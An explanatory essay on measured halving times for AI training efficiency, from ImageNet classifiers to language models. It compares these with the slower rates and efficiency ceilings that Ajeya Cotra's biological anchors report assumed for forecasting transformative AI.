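# How fast AI training becomes more efficient: measured halving times and the rate assumed in the biological anchors report

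## What a halving time measures

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Researchers usually state its speed as a halving time, the time it takes for that computation to drop by half. The two main estimates for image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories, are about 16 months and about 9 months. The best-known estimate for language models is about 8 months.

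Forecasters care about these numbers because what developers could train in 2040 depends partly on how much a given amount of computation can achieve by then. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft known as the biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could first afford to train an AI system that would transform the world economy. Cotra assumed a halving time of roughly two to three years, according to a visual summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Every estimate above is shorter than that, including the 16-month one, which Cotra knew about and deliberately adjusted to a slower rate. This raises the questions of whether the assumed rate was too slow and how much the forecast depends on it.

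### Two models, one score

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second measures a machine's speed instead. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, gives a figure of about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

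"Fixed performance" means a score that the researcher picks in advance, on a test that stays the same. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains why the score is held fixed. Computer scientists can rate a sorting algorithm by how the number of operations grows with the length of the list, but neural networks have no comparably clean measure, and the field mostly reported progress as higher scores, regardless of the computation used. Gains in score are hard to compare, because going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of about five points. If the score is fixed and only the number of operations varies, the comparison is a simple ratio of two operation counts.

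Suppose a laboratory trains a model in January 2020 with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model gets 70% of the questions on a test right. In January 2022 a second laboratory, using newer methods, reaches 70% on the same test with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute needed for that score has fallen by a factor of four, or two halvings, in 24 months, so the halving time is 12 months. Equivalently, efficiency has doubled every 12 months, and some papers report this same quantity as a doubling time.

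Now suppose the second laboratory spends the full 8 × 10^22 FLOP. With its newer methods, it can train a model that would have required 32 × 10^22 FLOP in 2020, and that model will presumably score well above 70%. The laboratory's effective compute is 32 × 10^22 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, here 2020. Effective compute is defined only relative to such a date, and the figure for the same training run would be different in 2015 FLOP.

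Better training data, like better algorithms, lowers the compute needed to reach a given score. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) could not separate the two effects. For this reason, a later newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress".

A halving time also covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it measures catch-up progress. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the gains made before a capability first appears are often much larger. In Go, for example, they thought that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the champion program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody runs that experiment, so the gain is missing from the data. But a forecast of transformative AI needs the rate for an ability that no model had when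 Cotra wrote, so any halving time used in it is an extrapolation from abilities that models did have.

### From yearly factors to months

Some authors give a yearly factor g instead, meaning that efficiency multiplies by g every year. After T months it has then grown by g^(T/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives the conversion:

T = 12 ln 2 / ln g

In the other direction, g = 2^(12/T). The table applies this to the rates at issue and compounds each of them over ten years.

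| Halving time | Yearly factor | Halvings in ten years | Total gain in ten years | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.32x | 4 | about 16x | middle of Cotra's range |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 7.5 | about 180x | image classifiers, first estimate |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 13.3 | about 10,000x | image classifiers, later estimate |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 15 | about 33,000x | language models |

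The halving times in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of less than four, but the efficiency gains they imply after ten years differ by a factor of about 2,000. Choosing 8 months instead of 30 can therefore move a forecast by many years. The difference is also large within Cotra's own range. Over a decade, a halving time of 24 months gives a 32x gain, while 36 months gives 10x.

Percentage growth in efficiency can also be mistaken for the percentage fall in the compute needed for a fixed score. Astral Codex Ten puts the rate Cotra assumed at 1.3x a year and the rate measured since at 3.0x. The formula gives halving times of about 32 months and 7.6 months for these rates. The post also describes them as yearly growth of 30% and 200%, which is correct for efficiency. When efficiency grows by 200% a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by two thirds.

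### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Algorithms are only one reason why developers can train better models each year. They also spend more, and each dollar buys more operations. The three factors multiply:

effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

If a developer triples its budget while the price of an operation halves, it can perform six times as many operations. If its methods also become four times as efficient, its effective compute rises 24-fold, but only the fourfold efficiency gain is algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, likewise combines investment and hardware prices into "physical FLOP" and has a separate setting for algorithmic progress.

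Hernandez and Brown did this multiplication for 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they had measured a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same period, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They considered this more speculative than the rest of their paper because they had measured the efficiency gain on image classifiers, while the largest runs trained quite different systems, such as the game-playing AlphaZero. For language models between 2014 and 2023, Ho and colleagues multiplied a millionfold increase in physical compute by an efficiency gain of about 22,000 to get a 22 billion-fold increase in effective compute. They got the 22,000 by extrapolating a trend over nine years and did not observe a gain of that size directly in their data.

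They credited slightly under two thirds of the 22 billion to physical compute. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on its orders of magnitude. Physical compute's factor of a million is six orders of magnitude and the other factor, 22,000, is a little over four, so physical compute accounts for six out of roughly ten.

An efficiency figure that counts operations excludes hardware gains, though people often mistakenly try to remove them from it. Hernandez and Brown reported that matching a landmark image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019. Compute here means the number of operations, and a faster chip does the same job with the same number of operations, only sooner and for less money. The whole 44-fold gain therefore comes from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown compared it with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law, a long-standing trend in chip-making taken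 here as a doubling every two years, would give over the same seven years. Dividing 44 by 11 would wrongly credit algorithms with only a factor of 4. The two gains multiply, so if prices followed Moore's law, the dollar cost of matching the classifier fell by 44 × 11, or about 480-fold.

Training costs in dollars depend on more than algorithms, so the other causes have to be divided out to measure algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown also cited DawnBench, a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a higher accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That drop reflects better algorithms, cheaper chips, falling cloud prices and fuller use of each chip. Measured in operations, Hernandez and Brown found about a tenfold gain at the same accuracy.

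### Where the rate enters the biological anchors report

Cotra's target is a single model that, copied and put to work everywhere, would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described this as growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The forecast starts with how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody can measure that, so Cotra used reference points from biology. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, adjusted upward to around 10^28 FLOP. The highest is the computation in animal nervous systems over all of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which are for a neural network somewhat larger than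 the brain and have medians from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Cotra told Filan that the possible requirements span about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra compared the requirement with a forecast of the compute a developer could afford. Rohin Shah explained the calculation in a summary posted beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 announcement of the report. The compute available in a given year is the money someone would spend on one training run times the operations a dollar buys. Cotra had spending reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP, while compute per dollar doubled every two and a half years. The efficiency term halves the requirement every two to three years until total improvement reaches a ceiling. The probability that compute is sufficient by some year is then the probability that the requirement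 has dropped below what is affordable. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Other descriptions, such as the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), express the efficiency term as growth in effective compute, which gives the same date because dividing the requirement by four is equivalent to multiplying the supply by four.

The assumed halving time greatly affects the estimate of training compute. One of the middle estimates has a median of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. Ignoring the ceiling, ten years of progress would reduce that to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with a halving time of 30 months, and to about 10^30 with a halving time of 8 months. The second figure is below the starting value of the lowest neural network estimate.

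### Scaling laws and confidence intervals

Measuring the rate is harder than the invented example suggests, because developers rarely train old designs at modern scale, and the pair of models with equal scores is often missing. Researchers fill the gap with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many past training runs that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its training compute. Ho and colleagues began from this one:

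L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink, and each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also relates loss to compute.

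A scaling law for an older method can be used to calculate how much compute that method would have needed to match a newer model. Dividing that amount by the compute the newer model used gives the efficiency gain. On a graph of capability against compute, as Epoch AI draws it, the better method shifts the whole line to the left. In the simplest case, the old and new lines are parallel. If they aren't, the gain varies with the amount of compute, and no single halving time describes it.

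Estimates obtained this way come with a confidence interval. For language models, Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the study could be repeated many times on fresh data, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval is wide, meaning that quite different halving times fit the data almost as well. It corresponds to yearly efficiency gains of 1.8x to 6.3x, which over a decade compound to about 340-fold and 100 million-fold respectively. The interval also assumes that the fitted formula is correct, so it allows for scatter in the data but not for a wrong formula. Still, even its slow end, 14.3 months, is well below 24 months, the fast end of Cotra's range.

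## Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

The 16-month halving time comes from a 2020 experiment by Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI. They trained a series of well-known image classifiers from scratch and counted how many operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. Ho and colleagues list the experiment as one of only a few early attempts to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning.

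The test was ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photographs. The full collection has more than 14 million pictures, but an annual contest that began in 2010 used a smaller version with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters trained on the contest's pictures. Its success set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Researchers were still using ImageNet seven years later, so it offered a long record of results on a single task.

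### Counting operations up to a threshold

ImageNet scores are often given as top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right label is among the model's five guesses. Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1%, the accuracy of a freely available re-implementation of AlexNet. They list 83.0% as the figure in the original AlexNet paper, but papers differ in how they score pictures. Hernandez and Brown scored every model on a single crop from the centre of each picture.

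The researchers took most of the designs from the example models for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and found existing code for MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small classifiers that need little compute. They trained fifteen models, including AlexNet, for 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures) each, with mostly standard settings and very little tuning. They did not retrain the sixteenth model, EfficientNet, and relied on figures from its developers. The headline result depends on EfficientNet because it is the newest model in the comparison and needs the least compute.

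Although each run lasted 90 epochs, they counted only the epochs a model needed to reach the threshold:

training compute ∝ operations per picture × pictures per epoch × epochs to threshold

A software tool counted the operations per picture, and its counts were checked against other methods for several models. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to classify a picture and trained for the full 90 epochs. Multiplying these figures by the 1.28 million pictures in each epoch gives about 8.9 × 10^16 operations. The published totals are three times this product, as is usual for training, because each step also includes a calculation backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. AlexNet's total is therefore about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion operations per picture and took only 4 epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy, so its total is about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 44 times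 less.

The schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a large effect on the counts. The standard recipe cuts the rate tenfold at fixed points, and many models trained this way crossed the threshold at exactly epoch 31, when the first cut came. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model they trained except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This hardly changed final accuracy, but it often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. For some models, a good part of the measured gain over AlexNet therefore comes from the training schedule rather than the network's design. EfficientNet's developers shortened the warm-up at the start of training from five epochs to one.

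### Six models on the frontier

Six of the sixteen models are on the efficiency frontier, meaning that each reached the threshold with less compute than any model before it. The table combines the operation counts with the publication dates in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanied the paper.

| Model | Published | Billion operations per picture | Epochs to threshold | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Reduction since AlexNet |
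|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 13 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 11 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6 | 44x |

The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needs more than twice as many operations per picture as AlexNet but reached the threshold in 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet took 24 epochs but needed less than a fifth as many operations per picture as AlexNet.

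The compute needed for this score fell by a factor of 44 in the 84 months from June 2012 to May 2019. That is about 5.5 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 44), or one every 15 months and a little over. Hernandez and Brown reported 16 months. The 44x gain is well above the 11x that Moore's law would have given. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said that AI researchers tended to expect something like 10x, when the measured gain up to 2018 was 25x.

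Progress along the frontier was uneven. At the start of April 2017, GoogLeNet still needed the least training compute of these models. Its 4.3x gain in 58 months implies a halving time of about 28 months. Three months later, with MobileNet and ShuffleNet out, the estimate would have been about 14 months. It then settles somewhat, since ending the series at ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018 gives just under 16 months. However, the trend is based on six points, and two releases in the same year account for a large part of it.

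The measured gain also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the other 28 added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if its developers had stopped at epoch 62, the overall gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. That would lengthen the halving time only to about 17 months, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain.

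Measuring the compute needed to reach 79.1% accuracy leaves out improvements beyond that level, which were much of what researchers achieved in the years after AlexNet. The ten models off the frontier illustrate this. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 both came after AlexNet and needed more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, but VGG-11 reached 86.8% by the end of training, compared with 79.0% for AlexNet in the same tests. ResNet-50, a 2015 design, reached 92.8%, but it needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the threshold, a smaller saving than GoogLeNet had already made.

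Hernandez and Brown also made a rougher comparison at 92.9%, the accuracy of ResNet-50, to see whether a harder threshold would change the rate. They found that a larger EfficientNet reached this level with 10 times less compute about four years later, and reported a halving time of 17 months. However, a tenfold gain in four years implies a halving time of about 14 months, and the compute figures in OpenAI's public list imply a gain of about 23x rather than 10x. The comparison suggests that efficiency improved at a broadly similar rate at the higher accuracy, but it is too loose to confirm the 16-month figure.

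### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown credited the 44x gain to five developments: sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search, and choosing a network of the right size for the task. Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections in the network. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network during training, and residual connections pass a layer's input directly on to later layers. In architecture search, a program tries out many designs.

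Hernandez and Brown had only limited evidence for how much each design feature contributed to the efficiency gains. A thorough study would remove the features one at a time and measure how much efficiency was lost. They did this in only a few cases and otherwise relied largely on what the original developers had credited. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, it failed to learn at all, so they couldn't measure that feature's contribution. Their clearest result came from shrinking ResNet-50 to suit the 79.1% threshold, which cut the compute it needed by a factor of 2.1. Fitting an existing design to an easier target can therefore account for a factor of two.

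### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown also looked for efficiency gains in other fields. For these, they relied mainly on published compute figures and details from developers rather than training models themselves.

| Task | Older and newer system | Gain | Interval | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
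| English-French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its retrained version | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

The calculation of the 61x figure illustrates their method. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which most later language models are based, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its full training run, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it matched Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by 20% of 3.3 × 10^18 gives about 61.

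All of these rates are much faster than 16 months, but each is calculated from only two systems. Two points always fit a line perfectly, so there is no scatter to show whether the pair is typical. Researchers also tend to pick pairs in which the newer system was a big success. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez called the Transformer a breakthrough and perhaps the most important development in language model design since 2015. A rate measured across such a jump is weak evidence of the rate in years without a comparable advance. The two translation rows are also not independent evidence, since the newer system in both is a Transformer.

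Short intervals make the estimated rate less reliable, because converting a gain into a rate magnifies any error in the gain or the dates. OpenAI's summary of the paper gives the Dota 2 interval as three months instead of two, which alone would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million. The two models came from different companies, and the difference in compute may not reflect any progress during that month.

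A more stable game also accounts for some of the 5x saving on Dota 2. The original system trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, but the retrained version faced only the final rules. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota 2 rates reflect the work of single research groups over short periods and shouldn't be compared directly with the rate for image recognition.

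They took these cases only as a reason to think that the image recognition figure was not unusually high. If Go systems gained just another 3x over the following five years, the total would be 24x in six years, about as fast as image recognition. Dota 2 would also match that pace with another 5x. Both fields could therefore slow sharply and still keep level with image classifiers. The argument is fair for Go and Dota 2, though both are tasks that a well-funded laboratory had chosen to work on intensively.

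### What the comparison controls for

Every model in the main experiment learned from the same pictures, an advantage most later estimates lack. Hernandez stressed this when Koehler and colleagues asked how the study could rule out better data as the cause. The 44x gain therefore came from the algorithms, if "algorithms" includes training recipes and network size as well as design. The task and the accuracy threshold also stayed the same throughout, and the study counted compute directly, whereas many later studies have to estimate how much a company used.

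Another strength is that nobody had been trying to reach 79.1% with little training compute. Developers wanted high final accuracy or models that took little compute to run, so they had no reason to tailor their designs to this measure. But this also puts the newer models at a disadvantage, because AlexNet's developers had tuned it for its own final accuracy, while the newer models passed that level on the way to a higher one. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that tuning the newer models for the threshold could only have increased the gain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* likewise argues that easy thresholds make algorithmic gains look smaller.

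Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute used in the final training run. Developers usually train many versions of a model to find good settings, and architecture search, which produced EfficientNet, takes additional compute. Including the compute for both kinds of search would make the 44x improvement smaller. But some advances made networks less sensitive to their settings, which reduced the number of failed runs, and the 44x figure leaves out those savings too. Hernandez and Brown didn't try to estimate either effect.

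They were more concerned that the experiment left out gains made before a capability first appears, in this case the advance that AlexNet itself represented. They thought these gains might be worth 100x or more, so they believed the experiment understated algorithmic progress. Hernandez agreed with Koehler and colleagues that the measured gain was "more like a floor". That seems right for image classification as a whole, but the 100x is a guess.

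The rate may not apply to other tasks. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed progress had been large. They expected similar rates on similar tasks, but acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

They also declined to predict whether the trend would continue, but they cited a longer one from mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization problem common in industry. Commercial software for these problems became about 500,000 times faster over some 20 years with the hardware held fixed, a doubling every 13 months, so steady exponential gains can last for decades in at least one field. However, the benchmark's author ran a company that sold such software.

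The 16-month figure covers models published between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit more efficient models, but its list for AlexNet-level accuracy ends with EfficientNet. By 2023 Hernandez thought the figure understated the pace of progress. He told Clearer Thinking that more recent work on image models pointed to efficiency doubling every nine to twelve months.

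## The rate assumed in the biological anchors report

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers. The halving times assumed in the biological anchors report are all longer, from two to three and a half years. Cotra gave two reasons why training efficiency would probably improve more slowly for a transformative model than for an image classifier, then chose the slower rates by judgment rather than calculating them from the measured rate.

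### Two papers and an advisor's estimate

The report covers the evidence in only two paragraphs, which Astral Codex Ten reprints. Cotra took both the 16-month figure and the 13-month trend for mixed-integer programming from Hernandez and Brown's paper. The mixed-integer programming series runs from 1996 to 2017, three times as long as the ImageNet series, but it is weaker evidence about training because a solver doesn't learn from data and the series measures how many seconds it takes to find an answer.

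The remaining source was Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Cotra knew of no other published attempt to quantify algorithmic progress systematically, but she hadn't done a full literature search. She chose not to examine Grace's paper in detail because most of it predates the boom in deep learning and concerns other kinds of task, and because its results are hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and one of the report's two technical advisors, who knew the results. Christiano thought they were consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months, similar to the ImageNet rate but slightly slower.

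Over ten years, a 36-month halving time gives a tenfold gain and a 13-month one gives a gain of about 600x. The range from 13 to 36 months already includes the two to three years Cotra assumed. A reader who trusted Grace's six domains more than ImageNet could have assumed 24 to 36 months without any adjustment. But Cotra called Hernandez and Brown the main source, and the assumed halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as their 16 months.

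Cotra didn't say how large an adjustment she meant to make. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, tried to infer it by guessing that Cotra's range began at 14 months before adjustment. The final range begins at 24 months, which implies a factor of about 1.7. Dividing the upper end of the final range, 36 months, by the same factor gives 21 months, so the unadjusted range would have been 14 to 21 months. This fits with Cotra giving more weight to the ImageNet result than to Christiano's reading of Grace. However, the calculation depends on the initial guess, and Cotra probably didn't apply a single factor to both ends of the range.

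### Why Cotra slowed the rate

Cotra suspected that the measured rates came from unusually favourable cases. Image classification is a narrow problem with a simple, well-defined score, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving it. They can't do this for a transformative task, because nobody has trained a model that performs one. The compute needed for such a model can fall only through work on proxies. For example, a new design might reduce the compute needed to train image classifiers or language models, and later do the same for a transformative model.

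This argument holds only if much of the progress on a benchmark is useless elsewhere. Some of the ImageNet gain probably is useless elsewhere. Shrinking ResNet-50 to suit an easy accuracy threshold cut training compute by a factor of about two, but has no obvious use in training a much more capable model. Residual connections, however, spread from image classifiers to the Transformer and so to most language models.

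The argument is also weaker than it looks, because researchers were optimising for ImageNet accuracy, not for the low training compute that Hernandez and Brown measured. It can still rest on the amount of effort that went into image classification in general, since a transformative model would have to learn much that is unrelated to images.

How much this should slow the rate depends on how closely the proxy resembles the target. Cotra's neural network anchors assume that developers will scale up existing designs, such as the Transformer. Cotra sketched how a company might automate customer service calls by training a general language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts and then improving it using people's ratings. Cotra thought that learning to write English that makes vague sense in context was probably a significant fraction of the work of training the model. If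 so, anything that reduces the compute needed to train language models also reduces the compute needed for a large part of this system, and there is little reason to expect slower progress. The case for a slower rate is stronger for skills such as running a long project, where it can take months to find out whether a model has done well.

Cotra's other reason was that a transformative task may consist of several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Halving the compute for the whole task could then require progress on each.

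Having many parts slows progress only if some of them improve more slowly than image classification did, perhaps because a limited number of researchers have to divide their time. If the compute needed for every part halves every 16 months, the total does too. But suppose a model's training compute is split equally between two skills, and the compute needed for one halves every 16 months while the compute needed for the other halves every 48 months. After four years, the fast-improving skill needs an eighth of its original compute and the slow one needs half. The total has fallen to 31% of what it was, an average halving time of about 29 months. The slow skill now accounts for 80% of the remaining compute, and its share keeps growing, so the overall halving time approaches 48 months.

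Even a modest lag in one area could therefore produce a rate in Cotra's range, but only if the skills depend on different methods. If one design handles text, images and movement, improving that design reduces the compute needed for all three.

The lack of a transformative model can also be an argument for a faster rate, if Hernandez and Brown were right to suspect that gains are largest before a capability first appears. Cotra adjusts for the difficulty of optimising for a task that no model can yet do, but not for the possibility that such tasks have more room for improvement. She acknowledges that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust the measured rates in the other direction.

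### How firmly Cotra held these numbers

Cotra opens the passage by warning that she has "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Of the forecast's four main components, she had spent the least time thinking about this one. Her announcement of the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the report's estimates in general as "very much in flux", because most of the work so far had gone into the structure of the framework. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on the other three components.

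Hadshar reports that Cotra considered the hardware price figures the most likely to be "knowably mistaken". Semiconductor specialists regularly publish detailed forecasts, but Cotra hadn't read them or interviewed any hardware experts. Talking to the right expert for an afternoon might have changed those figures. Cotra had much less to consult on algorithmic progress.

Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how much to slow the measured rates, and expected many readers to want different values. The report's supporting files include conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, as well as a template spreadsheet where readers can enter their own halving times and see how the forecast dates change.

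### A rate and a ceiling for each anchor

The halving time of "two to three years" summarizes six separate assumptions that Cotra made, one for each biological anchor. Cotra also set a ceiling on the total efficiency gain possible between 2020 and 2100.

The three neural network anchors differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. Epoch AI gives the ranges in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in a second. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 12 days, and the long horizon from there to about 32 years. The genome anchor is for a model with roughly as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

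| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling on total gain | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) | Time to reach the ceiling at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100x | 10^26 | 23 years |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100x | 3 × 10^29 | 20 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000x | 3 × 10^30 | 30 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000x | 3 × 10^31 | 20 years |
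| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000x | 10^34 | 27 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000x | 10^36 | 33 years |

The last column follows from the halving times and ceilings; the other figures are Cotra's. The short-horizon figures don't quite match, since a 100-fold reduction from 10^31 would give 10^29, but Cotra gave all the medians as approximations.

The lifetime anchor has the slowest rate and, with the short-horizon anchor, the lowest ceiling. Cotra reasoned, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that if a transformative model needs little compute with 2020 methods, those methods must already be fairly efficient and leave less to gain. If it needs as much compute as evolution, there is a lot of waste to remove.

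That is a sensible argument for different ceilings, but it less clearly justifies different rates, especially given Cotra's reasons for slowing them. Short-horizon training most resembles training an ordinary language model, for which researchers have good benchmarks. Long-horizon skills are much harder to test and optimise for directly. On the benchmark argument alone, progress should be faster for the short-horizon anchor, but Cotra assumed a halving time of three years for it and two years for the long-horizon anchor.

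The slower rates apply to the anchors with the lowest requirements, which developers can reach first and which therefore matter most to the early part of the forecast. The lowest anchor has a halving time of three and a half years, and the next two have halving times of three years. A single average rate for the whole model would make progress look faster than Cotra assumed for these anchors.

### How the rate and the ceiling work together

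The ceiling doesn't stop progress abruptly. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on forecasting AI, Cotra modelled algorithmic progress as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. One curve with this shape is:

G(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

G is the efficiency gain after t years, K is the ceiling and T is the initial halving time in years. The gain is close to 2^(t/T), its value without a ceiling, when t is small, and approaches K as t grows.

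For the medium-horizon anchor, K is 1,000 and T is 2. Starting from 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the formula gives these values:

| Years of progress | Gain without a ceiling | Gain with the ceiling | Requirement with the ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32x | 31x | 1 × 10^33 |
| 20 | about 1,000x | about 500x | 6 × 10^31 |
| 30 | about 33,000x | about 970x | 3 × 10^31 |

The ceiling makes almost no difference in the first decade. After 20 years it halves the efficiency gain, and after 30 years the model needs about 34 times more compute than it would without the ceiling. From then on, only cheaper chips and larger budgets can bring the required compute within budget. A shorter halving time would reduce the requirement to 3 × 10^31 FLOP sooner, but not below that.

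Cotra applied these rates from 2025 onwards. At a constant rate, the anchors would reach their ceilings between about 2045 and 2058, close to the forecast's median date of 2052. So the ceilings have little effect on the chance of transformative AI by 2035, but they do affect the chance by 2060.

The ceilings are also low compared with some of Cotra's own evidence. Image classifiers gained 44x in seven years, while the ceiling for the short-horizon anchor is 100x over the rest of the century. The solvers gained about 500,000x in some 20 years, five times the highest ceiling in the table. A solver isn't a neural network, and some problems may have less room for improvement. But if the solver trend is evidence for the rate, it is also evidence that total gains can be very large.

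### Breakthroughs

The halving times and ceilings cover only what Cotra called incremental progress, meaning steady improvement in network designs and learning algorithms. Cotra considered breakthroughs separately and defined them more narrowly than most people would, as advances that take the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or impossible to "broadly feasible". Hernandez called the Transformer a breakthrough, but developers could train useful translation systems before it existed. By Cotra's definition, a large gain on a task that was already feasible is incremental progress.

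It makes sense to treat the two separately, because a faster steady rate is a poor way to represent one discovery that removes the obstacle. If training with 2020 methods were impossible, there would be no finite requirement to halve. If it took 10^60 FLOP, halving that every two years for a century would still leave about 10^45 FLOP.

Epoch AI reports that Cotra gave the six anchors 90% of the weight and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that they are all too low. Cotra also thought the model understated the chance of transformative AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods. The possibility of a breakthrough is therefore a reason to raise the model's later probabilities, and Cotra did not build it into the halving time of two to three years. Shortening the halving time to account for breakthroughs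 as well would risk counting the same discoveries twice.

### What tournament forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a similar question two years later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), forecast risks to humanity. The question was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030.

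Hadshar inferred a halving time from the growth between the two dates. The superforecasters' median answers implied 1.6 years, or about 19 months. That is faster than any of Cotra's rates, although they were more conservative than Cotra about the other inputs. They expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra's figure for both was 2.5 years.

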